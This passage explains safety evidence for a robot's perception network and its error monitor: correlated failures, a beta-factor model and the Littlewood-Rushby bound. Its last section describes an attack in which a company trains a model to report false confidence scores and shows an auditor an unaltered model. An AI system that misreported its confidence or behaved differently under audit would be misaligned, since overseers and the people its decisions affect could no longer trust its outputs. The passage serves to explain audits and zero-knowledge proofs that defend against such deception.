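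Developers can also easily collect errors from simulated scenes and edited photographs, but they face the same difficulty. They need evidence that the monitor misses these errors about as often as it misses errors on the road, and the strongest evidence is a collection of errors from the road.

Retraining the network makes the old evidence less useful because it can lower the detection rate even if the monitor stays the same, as in the example with ten pixels. If it does, developers who combine the new error rate with the old detection rate will overestimate the robot's safety. They have to collect errors from the new network, which takes longer because there are fewer of them.

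### When the network and its monitor fail together

Developers could avoid this work by testing the network and the monitor separately only if the two failed independently. If the network fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs and the monitor on 1 in 100, independence would mean that both fail on 1 in a million. An experiment by Knight and Leveson in 1986 gives a strong reason to doubt such calculations. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran every version on a million test inputs. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of them, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Some inputs were harder than others, and programmers working separately made mistakes on the same ones.

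A network and its monitor often have much more in common than those programs. γ-SSL uses the same features to classify a pixel and to estimate its confidence in that class, so the features that give a horse's flank the wrong class can also give it high confidence. Even the separate failure predictor on Daftry and colleagues' drone used the same camera images as the depth estimates, so glare could affect both.

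Safety engineers often represent shared causes by a number $\beta$, the share of failures that affect both parts at once. Suppose the monitor misses every error with a shared cause and a share $m_0$ of the rest. It then misses

$$m = \beta + (1-\beta)m_0$$

of all errors. If $m_0$ is 1% and $\beta$ is 5%, the monitor misses almost 6%, and unnoticed errors are six times as common as the developers would expect from $m_0$ alone. Better detection of the other errors cannot bring $m$ below 5%. A second sensor, or a monitor trained on different data, can reduce $\beta$, although fog may still impair a camera and a laser scanner together.

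Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 that multiplication is legitimate in a special case. They considered a complex system paired with one so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. If the complex system fails with probability $p_A$, and there is a probability $p_B$ that the simple one is not perfect, then both fail on a given occasion with probability at most

$$p_A \times p_B$$

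The simple system either contains a flaw or does not, whatever the input, so difficult inputs cannot make a flaw more likely to exist. With $p_A$ at 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that the simple system is flawed, the bound is 1 in 100,000. Developers still have to estimate these two numbers carefully, because a misunderstanding about what counts as safe could make both estimates too optimistic.

This result helps little with a learned monitor. Such a monitor is almost certainly imperfect, so $p_B$ is practically 1 and the bound is no better than the network's own error rate. The result is better suited to a short rule that engineers can verify completely, such as braking when a laser scanner measures a solid object within the stopping distance. Even then, the developers have to account separately for scanner failures. Such a rule could stop a robot before it hits a horse, but it could not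 detect that the network has confused the pavement with the road.

### Auditing reported confidence

The evidence so far assumes that a company reports its network's confidence honestly. In *Confidential Guardian* (2025), Rabanser, Papernot and colleagues showed that a company can train a network to give false confidence scores without making it less accurate. They were concerned that a lender could make its model seem uncertain about people it wants to refuse, then use that uncertainty to turn them down while appearing cautious.

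The attack changes the training loss for the chosen inputs. The network learns to give the right class only slightly more probability than the others. With three classes, it might output 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The right class still has the largest probability, so an accuracy test would not detect the attack, but a threshold of 0.5 would reject all of these answers.

An auditor can discover this by comparing confidence with accuracy on labelled data. If nearly all the answers with a confidence of 0.4 are right, the network is far less confident than it should be. The data must include some of the affected inputs, or the calibration will look normal. The company could evade the audit by running an unaltered model for the auditor and the altered one for customers. Rabanser and colleagues therefore add a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the company prove cryptographically that a particular model produced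 the scores without revealing the model's parameters.

A robot company may have the opposite incentive. Confidence scores that are too high would reduce stops and requests for remote help, making the robots look more capable until one had an accident. Comparing accuracy with confidence could expose this too, because accuracy would be lower. However, the proof establishes only which model produced the scores, and good calibration does not guarantee a high detection rate. To check that rate, the auditor needs labelled errors that the company did not select.
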